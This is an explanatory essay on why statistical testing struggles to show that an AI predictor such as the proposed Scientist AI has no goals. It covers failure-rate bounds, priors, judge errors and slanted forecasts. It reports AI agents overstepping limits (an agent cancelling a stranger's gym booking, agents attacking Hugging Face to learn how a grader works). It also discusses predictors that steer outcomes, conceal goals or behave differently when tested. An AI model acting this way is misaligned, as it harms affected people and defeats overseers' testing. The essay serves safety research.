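# Limits of statistical testing as evidence that an AI predictor has no goals

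## A predictor without goals and what it means to test for it

An AI predictor answers a question with a probability or a forecast and takes no other action. A weather model that gives a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow is a narrow example. Some AI safety researchers propose building very capable and much more general predictors, which could estimate the probability that a drug will work or that a software update will bring down a hospital's network. They reason that a system that only answers questions, and has no stake in the consequences of its answers, should be safer than one that pursues objectives in the world. The idea is older than today's AI, and earlier writers called such a machine an oracle.

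The proposal depends on the predictor having no goals of its own, so someone has to establish this before people rely on it. Testing is the natural way to do so, but how much a test could show is harder to judge than it looks, partly because "it has no goals" is an unusual claim to test.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is perhaps the most fully worked-out design of this kind. It is the project of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan in words, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formulates its central component mathematically. Neither paper describes a finished system, and parts of the design exist so far only as lists of requirements.

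The design is based on a diagnosis of how present systems come to have goals. A large language model first learns to predict how human texts continue. Humans have aims, including self-preservation, so a model that becomes good at continuing their texts may also come to pursue their aims. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the rater. A goal can emerge during this training without any engineer specifying it, and the model's stated answers may not reveal it. Staying switched on and gaining influence would help a system achieve almost any goal it might have.

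Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give recent examples of what goals can lead AI systems to do when they are able to act. An Australian man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on the waitlist, and could not restore that person's place afterwards. In a far more serious case in July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how an automated grader would judge their work on a test.

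Scientist AI is meant to predict what agents will do without being an agent itself, much as a criminologist can forecast burglaries without committing them. A machine could model liars and schemers in detail, and even forecast the effects of its own answers, without those effects influencing what it answers.

The predictor takes a pair (x, y), where x is the context to assume and y is a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". It returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad range of possible explanations of the world and updating on a fixed body of data. The predictor keeps no memory between queries.

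The training data record most human writing as something that somebody wrote. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data record that the company announced this on a certain date, and the predictor must still estimate whether the product is safe. The predictor therefore treats people's claims and aims as evidence to explain. The hope is that this makes it less likely to imitate them.

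The designers also require consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on how the predictor's deployed answers affect the world. This rules out even choosing between two saved versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release, because a version could make smaller errors by nudging events towards its own forecasts.

A predictor without goals can still forecast consequences. Lu and Bengio imagine a separate program that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault and how likely it is to interrupt an essential service. Explicit safety thresholds then determine whether the patch is installed. All planning happens in the surrounding program, called the scaffold, which people can read and audit. The complete system may well be an agent, but the claim about goals concerns only the predictor.

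The safety of Scientist AI depends heavily on its having no goals. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients: intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness. They hold that the dangerous kind of agency needs all three. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the means to act to returning numbers, and aims to remove goals altogether. But people act on those numbers, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a question-answering machine can influence the world through its users. A predictor with a million readers would therefore have considerable means to pursue any goal it had.

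### What the claim of having no goals amounts to

Here, a predictor is goal-free if its outputs are never selected for the effects they will have on the world. This selection could happen during training, when developers or an algorithm keep one version of the network over another, or inside the finished network as it computes an answer. In either case, the predictor would give its answer partly because of the effects that answer will have.

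A goal-free predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data or computing time, and its errors may do harm. It can also have knowledge of consequences without having goals. But accuracy itself can be a goal in the relevant sense. Bengio and colleagues point out that a machine that maximised the long-run accuracy of its forecasts might do so by making the world more predictable.

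The 2025 proposal defines goal-directedness slightly differently. It calls a system goal-directed if the system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and it counts a classifier that gives one class double weight as having a preference. Under the definition above, such a classifier is skewed toward one class but has no goal, unless the extra weight makes its outputs depend on what they will cause.

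A predictor can also have a goal without making errors, as a toy case from the 2026 paper shows. A counter moves one step up or down at each tick. Before each tick, the predictor announces the probability of a step up, and any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability. If the predictor announces 0.6, for example, the chance of a step up becomes 0.6. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, and accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another.

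Now suppose that a predictor announces 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. This will drive the counter to 10 and keep it near there, and checking the forecasts against the results will reveal no error. If the predictor announces these values because of where they send the counter, it has a goal. Bengio and colleagues use this case to show that a predictor satisfying their formal symmetry condition could not steer towards such a target. They acknowledge that the condition does not rule out a target at zero, the point of symmetry. Real forecasts can also influence their own outcomes, though more weakly. A widely believed prediction about an election or a share price may help bring about what it predicts, and sometimes more than one prediction would come true if made.

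Calling a predictor goal-free means claiming that no input, now or later, will draw out goal-serving behaviour. One clear counterexample refutes that claim, while clean answers support it only for the questions that were asked. Those will always be a tiny fraction of the possible questions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10<sup>80</sup> strings of 20 words, and although nearly all are gibberish, the meaningful ones are still far too many for any testing programme to cover. Later inputs matter even if the predictor keeps no memory and never changes after release, because next year's users will ask about people and events that no tester could have put into a question this year.

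The claim that a predictor's forecasts are well calibrated on medical questions is about an average, so a fair sample of medical questions can estimate it, more closely as the sample grows. Sampling doesn't work this way for the claim that a predictor never does something, because that claim is not about an average.

The predictor's designers, Bengio and colleagues, acknowledge that it is hard to test or certify from black-box behaviour (inputs and outputs alone) that training is consequence-invariant. They take a similar view of the related claim that dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar training scores. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute that claim, but finding few could not certify it without further argument.

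Tests can still be informative. The same paper observes that intention is statistically recognisable because it reliably produces an outcome that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach. In the toy case, a counter that moves up or down with equal chances will typically be about 30 steps from its starting point after a thousand ticks. If a counter instead stays close to 10 for all but the first few ticks, there are strong grounds to suspect that something is steering it. A predictor that shows no such pattern is harder to judge, because it may have no goal or it may have one that it had no occasion to pursue during the test.

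### A rate and a property

In testing for goals, a failure is an output, or a pattern of outputs, that serves a goal instead of answering the question. The failure rate is the chance of a failure per query. Engineers usually state failure rates for continuously running machines per hour of operation, so comparing those figures with per-query rates requires knowing the number of queries per hour. The failure rate depends on both the predictor and the mix of questions, so it may change with the mix even if the predictor stays the same.

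Having a goal is a property of the predictor itself. A goal-free predictor has a failure rate of zero on every mix of questions, but a low failure rate on one mix does not show that a predictor is goal-free. Suppose a predictor has a goal that leads it to slant its answers only when someone asks whether to replace it, and that one query in ten million asks this. Its failure rate is then one in ten million, and an assessor who put a million queries drawn from this mix to it would have about a 90 per cent chance of never asking the relevant question.

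People easily confuse the rate at which a predictor's answers serve a goal with the probability that it has a goal, because the same number can describe either. If one in a million is the failure rate per query, a predictor that answers a billion queries a year will give about a thousand answers a year that serve some goal. If one in a million is the probability that the predictor has any goal, it will almost certainly never give such an answer, but there is a remote chance that it has a goal and gives such answers at an unknown rate. Somebody deciding whether to rely on the predictor needs to know which of these the number describes.

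The probability that a predictor has a goal is a credence, which is the probability an assessor gives to a claim in light of all the evidence. Statistical confidence, by contrast, is a property of a testing procedure, namely how often it would reject a system that is worse than the claimed bound.

Suppose a coin lands tails with probability p, and count each tail as a failure. The probability of 20 tosses without a tail is (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>, which is about 0.05 when p = 0.14. If we toss a coin 20 times and reject it if any tail appears, we will therefore reject a coin with a failure rate of 14 per cent or more at least 95 per cent of the time. This is why, after 20 tosses without a tail, we can say with 95 per cent statistical confidence that the failure rate is below 14 per cent per toss. The 95 per cent describes the procedure, not the probability that this coin's rate is below 14 per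 cent, and it is even less informative about whether the coin has a tail side.

The assessor needs a credence for that, and cannot get one from the tosses alone. Suppose the coin came from a jar of 1,000, of which one has heads on both sides and the rest are fair. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million attempts, so after 20 heads in a row the assessor should be about 99.9 per cent sure of holding the two-headed coin.

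Now suppose that the other 999 coins do have tails, but are weighted to show a tail only once in 100 tosses. Such a coin passes the test 82 per cent of the time. The assessor's credence in holding the two-headed coin should now be about 1 in 800, hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 before the first toss. The tosses and the statistical confidence are the same as before, and only the assessor's prior knowledge of how a coin can have a tail and not show it has changed.

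An assessor who has only a predictor's answers is like someone who can toss a coin but not turn it over to look, and who has no labelled jar either. Other evidence may help, such as the mathematical bound that Bengio and colleagues offer, under assumptions, on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. But an outsider can run tests without taking the designers' reasoning on trust, so it matters how far tests alone can raise an assessor's credence that a predictor is goal-free. It also matters whether that is far enough, given that aviation works to a figure of one in a billion per hour for failures that would destroy a single aircraft.

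## What a run of tests without failure can show

The reasoning that gave a bound of 14 per cent from 20 coin tosses without a tail works for any number of tests. Reliability engineers use it to decide how much they can claim for software that has never failed a test, which is often less than they need. For a predictor, it gives the number of answers without a failure that an assessor must see before claiming a particular failure rate. That number may be feasible or far too large, depending largely on whether the claim is per query or per hour.

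### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an assessor draws n queries independently from the predictor's operational profile (the distribution of inputs it receives in real use) and finds no failures. How high could p, the predictor's failure rate per query, still be?

As with the coin, the assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

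Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. So n clean queries support a failure rate below 3/n with 95 per cent statistical confidence. For 99 per cent, the bound is 4.6/n, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6. With 20 tosses, the approximation gives 15 per cent and the exact figure is 14 per cent. The approximation becomes more accurate as n grows.

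Statisticians call the 95 per cent version the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. A model that produces none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited public collection, could still do so on up to 0.57 per cent of such prompts, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, and a run without failure on it lowers the bound only to one in 701.

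The upper bound on the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of tests run without failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for software that acts only on demand, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 demands without failure, and a rate below one in 10,000 takes 46,000. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. For a rate of one in a million, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a figure of 4.61 million tests.

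A run of n tests without failure gives almost no evidence about failure rates well below 3/n. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails once in 2,000. The worse model is 77 per cent as likely as the better one to pass all 520 prompts, so a pass hardly helps to distinguish them.

### Butler and Finelli's million years

Aviation requires far lower failure rates than these. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked whether testing could establish such low rates. They used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour.

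Their main example is a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
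| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow a tester more than 10 copies.

These are average waiting times for a system that only just meets the requirement. The zero-failure bound requires longer. For 95 per cent confidence in a rate below one in 10 billion per hour, a tester needs 30 billion hours without failure, which is 3.4 million years for one copy and 342 years for 10,000. Butler and Finelli also get 342 years in their appendix, using another method. They want to distinguish the required system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good system and a 1 per cent risk of accepting the bad one, and find that the tester must wait for three failures. Stopping at the first failure would be quicker, but with the same 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good system, the tester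 would accept the bad one more than half the time.

When a tester repairs each fault as it appears, reliability growth models estimate the repaired program's failure rate from the trend over its earlier repairs, without a fresh round of tests. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs, labelled A1, failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on about 0.08 per cent after the sixth. In the fitted trend, each repair cuts the failure rate by about three quarters.

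For a program that handles 10 inputs a second, the requirement of one failure in a billion missions comes to 2.78 × 10<sup>−15</sup> failures per input. The trend line for A1 reaches this level after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to cause one. For the other five programs, the figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures hold only if the trend continues through failure rates too low for anyone to observe. Butler and Finelli also considered having several separately written programs vote, and concluded that showing the programs fail independently would take an infeasible amount of testing.

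Littlewood explains that the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. He also raises an objection that is serious for a predictor. The last repair may have introduced a new fault, and the record from before the repair cannot rule this out. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests since the repair.

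If an assessor finds an answer that serves a goal and the developers retrain the predictor, the count of clean tests should restart at zero. Developers usually repair a neural network by training it further, which can change its answers to questions unrelated to the failure, so there is even less reason to count the tests from before the repair.

### What a clean record implies about the future

The bounds so far describe a testing procedure. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system may prefer to ask how likely it is to get through the next year, which requires a credence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for some time without failure, and the assessor has no other evidence in its favour, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing.

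The answer depends on the assessor's prior, that is, on the credences held before the test. It follows from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. Let λ be the failure rate per hour. A system with rate λ gets through t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure with probability e<sup>−λt<sub>0</sub></sup>, so after such a record the assessor's credence is spread over the possible rates in proportion to this quantity. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over all the rates gives

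t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

which is one half when t equals t<sub>0</sub>. An assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure of a year without failure needs a clean record of 99 years first. Counting queries instead of hours makes almost no difference to the formula. If a predictor passes a billion test queries and then goes into service at a billion queries a day, there is an even chance that it will fail on its first day.

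With this prior, the assessor's credence after n clean tests that the failure rate is below 3/n is also 95 per cent. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes 95 per cent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the claimed property. This is right for the uniform prior but can be badly wrong for others, as the jar of coins showed.

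The uniform prior is not neutral, however. Spread over failure rates per query from 0 to 1, it gives a credence of only one in a billion to the rate being below one in a billion. An assessor could reasonably give much higher credence to such low rates if the predictor's designers took care to give it no goals. But clean tests cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a nonzero rate far below 3/n, so the choice between them would still depend on the reasons for the prior.

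### Why a predictor is easier to test than an aircraft

Butler and Finelli had flight control computers in mind, which handle 10 or more inputs a second and which testers can rarely run much faster than real time. But testers with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a predictor at once, each answering a different question.

In fact Butler and Finelli found that speed can solve the problem for some systems. They took the same requirement, one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, and supposed that a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. The expected time to a first failure then depends on how often the system receives an input in real use:

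| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A system that receives one input a day has few opportunities to fail during a mission, so it can meet the requirement with a much higher failure rate per input. At a tenth of a second per test, the tester can also run through a year's inputs in less than a minute. Butler and Finelli accepted that feasible testing could reach the ultra-high reliability region for a system like this. They set the case aside because they were studying real-time systems, and such systems are not usually real-time. They also doubted that a tenth of a second was realistic, since systems that receive inputs less often tend to need more computing time for each one, and the tester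 also has to check every answer.

A predictor could well be a system of this kind. Three billion queries without a failure would support, at 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below one in a billion per query. A service that can handle a billion queries a day could answer them in three days. The test would cost $3 million at a hypothetical tenth of a cent per query, or $30 million at one cent, and a large AI company could pay either sum without much difficulty. If the predictor computes at length before it answers, and each query costs a dollar, the test would cost $3 billion.

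In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and noted that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show, although others often cited them for one. They said the limit depends on the system, the evidence that can be collected about it, and the budget. As far as the number of tests is concerned, testing can show that a predictor's failure rate is as low as one in a billion queries.

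### From queries to hours

But even a failure rate of one in a billion queries would allow about one failure a day in a predictor that answers a billion queries a day.

Suppose the operator wants the whole service to meet aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. A billion queries a day is about 42 million an hour, so the failure rate must be below 2.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> per query. Supporting this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> queries without a failure. The service would take about 342,000 years to answer that many at its deployed rate, and even at a tenth of a cent each they would cost $125 trillion.

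The number of queries cancels out of the 342,000 years. If users ask more questions per hour, the predictor needs a lower failure rate per query and the tester needs more tests, but a tester with the same capacity as the service can also run more tests per hour. What remains is three billion hours, exactly as for a machine that nobody can speed up. The tester gains only by asking questions faster than the users do. The following table gives the requirement for one failure in a billion hours at 95 per cent confidence, for a tester who can run a billion queries a day:

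| Queries in real use | Highest failure rate per query | Clean tests needed | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 2.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 125 million | 3 hours |
| 1 a minute | 1.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 180 billion | 6 months |
| 1 million a day | 2.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 342 years |
| 1 billion a day | 2.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 342,000 years |

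Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore holds for a predictor in heavy general use, but not for one that answers only a few questions. It would be hard to solve the problem in the last row by buying more computers for the test. Butler and Finelli observed that designers of real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have, which leaves little for testing faster than real time. Something similar is probably true of a popular predictor, because a company with spare capacity for a billion queries a day will usually want to sell that capacity.

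One reason to count the whole service as one system is that all the customers use the same network, so if it has a goal, it has that goal for all of them. The operator could instead apply the target to each customer separately. If a thousand customers each ask a million questions a day, every customer is then in the third row and the test takes 342 years, which is still out of reach.

The first row looks much more encouraging on time and cost, but the test questions would be hard to supply. Suppose an authority consults a predictor once a day before deciding whether to restart a reactor. By this calculation, it could test the predictor to aviation's standard in an afternoon for $125,000, at a tenth of a cent per query. The test would need 125 million realistic questions of the kind the predictor will receive. At one a day, real use would take 342,000 years to supply them, so somebody would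 have to invent nearly all of them.

### Searching instead of sampling

The zero-failure bound applies when testers sample questions at random. A tester who suspects a particular goal can do better, for example by building a long series of questions around situations in which that goal would matter. Kaur illustrates how much this could help in principle with a testing campaign that would report a failure 90 per cent of the time for an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time for an acceptable one. If a single campaign reports no failure, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testing with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to lower the odds as much, if the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often.

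This is an exception to the arithmetic above, but testers need a way to estimate the 90 per cent. Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model that testers know has the property in question. They can run the campaign on the reference model many times and count how often it detects the property. To test for goals, they would need a predictor that they know has a goal, and questioning would have to reveal that goal about as easily as it would reveal any goal in the predictor being tested. If the predictor being tested behaves differently when it can tell that it is under test, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high for that predictor. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many questions it contains, because the tester chooses each question based on the last answer.

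### The assumptions behind the numbers

The figures for random sampling depend on four assumptions: the tests are independent, the failure rate is constant, the queries come from the real operational profile, and a perfect judge decides whether each answer is a failure. Ladkin sets out much the same conditions for safety software, and Zhao (2026) does so for language models in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. Zhao stresses that running more tests cannot correct for a biased judge, an unrepresentative set of questions or a mistaken assumption of independence.

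A predictor without memory meets part of the independence condition better than most software does. According to Ladkin, the mathematics suits programs that return to a known initial state after each use, as some reactor protection systems do. It fits operating systems poorly because their behavior depends on everything that has happened since they started. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe starts afresh with every query. But if the surrounding program feeds earlier answers back to it as context, one slanted answer may lead to others.

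The test questions are a bigger problem. Nobody can write three billion by hand, so a program would have to generate them from templates, or another model would have to write them. Questions from the same template tend to pass or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, in which n tests in clusters of m count as only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tests, where ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, three billion queries count as about 880 million. With clusters of 1,000 at the same correlation, they count as about 30 million, and the lowest failure rate they can support is one in ten million instead of one in a billion. Kaur says the correction is only approximate, but clustering always makes a clean run weaker evidence.

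A single query is sometimes too small to serve as a test. In the toy case of the counter, no single forecast reveals the steering, so each test would have to be a whole run of forecasts. If each run takes 1,000 queries, three billion queries provide three million tests. If none fails, they support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million per run. The assessor cannot convert this into a rate per query without knowing how the failures arise.

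A constant failure rate requires, among other things, a predictor that stays the same. Zhao cites a comparison that found substantial differences in behaviour between ChatGPT versions only months apart. If developers release a new version every month, a service that handles a billion queries a day will collect about 30 billion answers from each version. The lowest failure rate that a month without failures could support is one in 10 billion per query, and by then the next version would be arriving. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt accelerated testing and reliability growth to AI, but they hold that systems that change so quickly also urgently need new measurements.

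The questions must also resemble those that users will ask. Kaur points out that a clean result on test questions puts no upper limit on failures in real use unless some argument connects the two.

A perfect judge is harder to assume once computers can run enormous numbers of tests, because the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the judge are completely trustworthy (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). Judging can also take most of the time. When Ashmore tested a control algorithm automatically, each processor core ran 320 tests a second, compared with around a million when it ran the algorithm without checking the answers. That judge was a program working from a formal specification, and no such specification exists for "this forecast serves a goal". A person who spent one minute on each of three billion forecasts would need 50 million hours, or about 25,000 working years. A program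 or another AI model would therefore have to do most of the judging, and if it were wrong once in a million verdicts, the test would contain 3,000 wrong verdicts.

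## What counts as a failure when the property is having no goal

A flight control computer has a specification of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, so a program can usually check whether the computer has failed. A predictor's task is also easy to state. It must give the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. But for most questions worth asking, people need the predictor because they have no independent way to work out that probability.

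Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an "oracle" is whatever tells the tester the right output, not a question-answering machine. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) lists it among the reasons traditional testing struggles with machine learning. When a system sorts pictures of dogs and cats, a person can check its answers by looking at the pictures. Goals are harder to judge because the failure lies in why the predictor gave an answer, and the answer itself may look ordinary.

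### Accurate, mistaken and slanted answers

Suppose a predictor gives a 62 per cent chance that a regulator will approve a merger, and the regulator approves it. The best estimate available may have been 62 per cent. Or it may have been 55 per cent, and the predictor answered 62 either because it had too little data about this regulator or because a higher forecast would raise the share price of a company it favours. Only the last of these three cases is a failure, but the answer and the outcome are the same in all of them.

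More exactly, an answer is a failure if its effects on the world influenced it more than accuracy required. Some influence is necessary when a forecast affects its own outcome, because the predictor has to account for that effect to be accurate. In the toy case of the counter, the predictor that steers towards 10 fails by this definition, although all its forecasts are correct.

The same announcements could be acceptable if the scaffold had chosen them. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. A judge who sees only the final output cannot tell whether the scaffold or the predictor made the choice, so testers looking for goals should query the predictor directly.

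Testers often get around the oracle problem with metamorphic testing, which checks whether the answers to related questions are consistent. For example, the probabilities of rain and of no rain should add up to one whatever the weather. To detect a goal this way, a tester needs pairs of questions that an honest predictor would treat alike but a steering one would treat differently.

The symmetry condition that Bengio and colleagues propose supplies such pairs for the counter. The counter's world stays the same if up is swapped with down and each number with its negative. A predictor that meets the condition must therefore give a step up from 5 the same probability as a step down from −5. The predictor that steers towards 10 gives the step up from 5 a probability of 3/4 and the step down from −5 a probability of 1/4, so two questions are enough to show that it fails the condition.

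Real questions rarely have a symmetrical counterpart. Approving a merger and blocking it, for example, are not symmetrical events, and Bengio and colleagues note that a valid exchange of two outcomes must preserve the logic of the entire world. A tester must find such an exchange before showing that a predictor violates the symmetry. A predictor without goals can also violate it by making lopsided errors, so the tester would still need to explain the violation.

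### Detecting a small slant

If single answers reveal so little, a tester can look at many of them together. Suppose a predictor adds one percentage point to its forecasts whenever this helps a particular company, and the tester has collected n such forecasts on questions whose outcomes are now known. If about half of the events happened, the standard error of the observed frequency is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n

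With 10,000 questions, the standard error is half a percentage point, so a slant of one point is two standard errors from zero. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a slant of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many questions, or one million.

If the tester raises an alarm when the measured slant exceeds two standard errors, and two standard errors equal one point, a predictor with a true slant of exactly one point will set it off only about half the time. Detecting that slant 95 per cent of the time takes about 33,000 questions.

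Faster computers give only limited help. They can produce a million forecasts in minutes, but someone still has to check each forecast against what happened. A team that collects 100 resolved questions a day will have 10,000 after about three months and a million after 27 years. Weather and share prices supply outcomes much faster, but the predictor may have no reason to slant those forecasts.

The figures also hold only if the tester knows which forecasts to examine. If the predictor slants only one forecast in 100 and the tester averages over all of them, the one-point slant shrinks to a hundredth of a point, which takes 100 million questions to detect. The slant could even cancel out in the average, because a predictor that favours a company would raise some forecasts and lower others.

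A tester could instead check 1,000 companies separately, but about 45 of them would then show a slant of more than two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to four standard errors would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the tester would then need to ask 40,000 questions about each company for a one-point slant to reach that threshold. Even a real slant might come from unrepresentative training data rather than a goal.

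Small slants can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the scaffold for the program that proposes software patches installs a patch only if the predictor puts the risk of interrupting an essential service below 1 per cent. A predictor could get a patch installed by reporting a risk of 0.9 per cent when the best estimate is 1.1 per cent. Detecting this slant at even two standard errors would take about 11,000 such patches, which would cause about 120 interruptions when the predictor had forecast 98. The scaffold would have rejected all of these patches if the predictor had reported the best estimate.

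### Failures that the judge misses

The zero-failure bound of 3/n assumes that the judge recognises every failure. Suppose instead that the judge misses a share m of them. If the true failure rate is p, the judge reports failures at a rate of only p(1 − m), and a run without reports puts a bound on that smaller number:

p(1 − m) < 3/n, so p < 3 / (n(1 − m))

For three billion tests in which the judge reports nothing, the bounds at 95 per cent confidence are:

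| Share of failures missed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion |
| 50% | 1 in 500 million |
| 90% | 1 in 100 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in a million |
| 100% | No bound |

A judge that misses half of all failures only doubles the bound, and the tester can make up for this by running twice as many tests. The bound becomes useless only when the judge misses nearly all failures of some kind. In the extreme case, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, a language model that approves every answer gives even a bad system a perfect score.

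If a capable predictor conceals its goal, there is a serious possibility that tests would miss nearly all of the resulting failures. The predictor could limit itself to slants that fall within the range of honest disagreement and that it could plausibly justify. For these failures, m may be close to 1, and this is also the value of m that testers are least able to measure.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how testers can allow for an imperfect judge when they can measure its errors. People label a small set of answers as failures or non-failures, and the judge labels the same answers. By comparing the labels, testers estimate how often the judge detects a real failure and how often it mistakes a non-failure for one. They use both estimates, allowing for their uncertainty, to interpret the judge's verdicts on a much larger set.

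One of their simulations uses 100 human-labelled answers and a failure threshold of 25 per cent. A system that fails at that rate gives about 25 failures to measure the judge on. At a failure rate of one in a billion, people would have to label three billion answers, and recognise the failures among them, to find about three.

Testers could instead check the judge by planting failures. If it catches all of 300 planted failures, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses less than 1 per cent of failures of that kind. But testers can plant only the kinds of failure they know how to make, and a capable predictor may hide its goals in other ways. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) makes the more general point that a judge's systematic bias is hard to estimate without the correct labels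 the judge was supposed to replace.

Measured error rates give some idea of how often today's model judges are wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports tests of eight of them on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers to an instruction. Reversing the order of the answers, which should make no difference, changed 32 per cent of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent for much stronger models from MiniMax. A judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders, so a rate of 14.7 per cent implies an error rate of at least 7 per cent, averaged over the two orders. The benchmark does not test whether a judge can detect a goal, so these errors are weak evidence about m for a concealed goal.

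Adding more judges works well only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges misses 10 per cent of failures and their errors are independent, all three will miss one failure in 1,000. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models dependent errors with a beta-binomial distribution, in which a correlation of 0.5 raises that rate to about one in 26. Judges trained on similar texts may well miss the same failures, and a predictor trained on those texts too could be well placed to find the failures they miss.

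### False alarms

A judge can also report failures that did not happen. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 answers, far less often than the errors just described. Three billion tests will then produce about 300,000 false alarms. If the predictor's true failure rate is one in a billion, the same tests will include about three real failures.

At an hour each, people could check 300,000 alarms in about 150 working years, which a large company could afford. But the reviewers would need to distinguish a goal from an honest mistake much more reliably than the judge did. If they wrongly confirmed one alarm in 1,000, they would report 300 false failures and at most three real ones.

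A tester might hope to skip the checking and look for a slight excess of alarms. In the formula that Feng and colleagues use, the expected rate of alarms is

f + (d − f)p

where f is the false-alarm rate, d is the share of true failures that the judge detects, and p is the true failure rate. For a nearly perfect detector, a failure rate of one in a billion raises the alarm rate from 0.0001 to 0.000100001. The number of false alarms in three billion tests varies by about 550 from one run to another, which completely hides three extra alarms. For the excess to reach two standard errors, the tester would need 400 trillion tests, or about 1,100 years at a billion a day. The tester would also have to know f to within a few parts in a million.

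### Why similar questions are not independent tests

Many questions generated from one template can provide almost no more evidence than a single question. For example, a program might insert 1,000 pairs of company names into the same question about a merger. If the predictor has a goal that concerns hospitals, it may have no reason to slant any of the answers.

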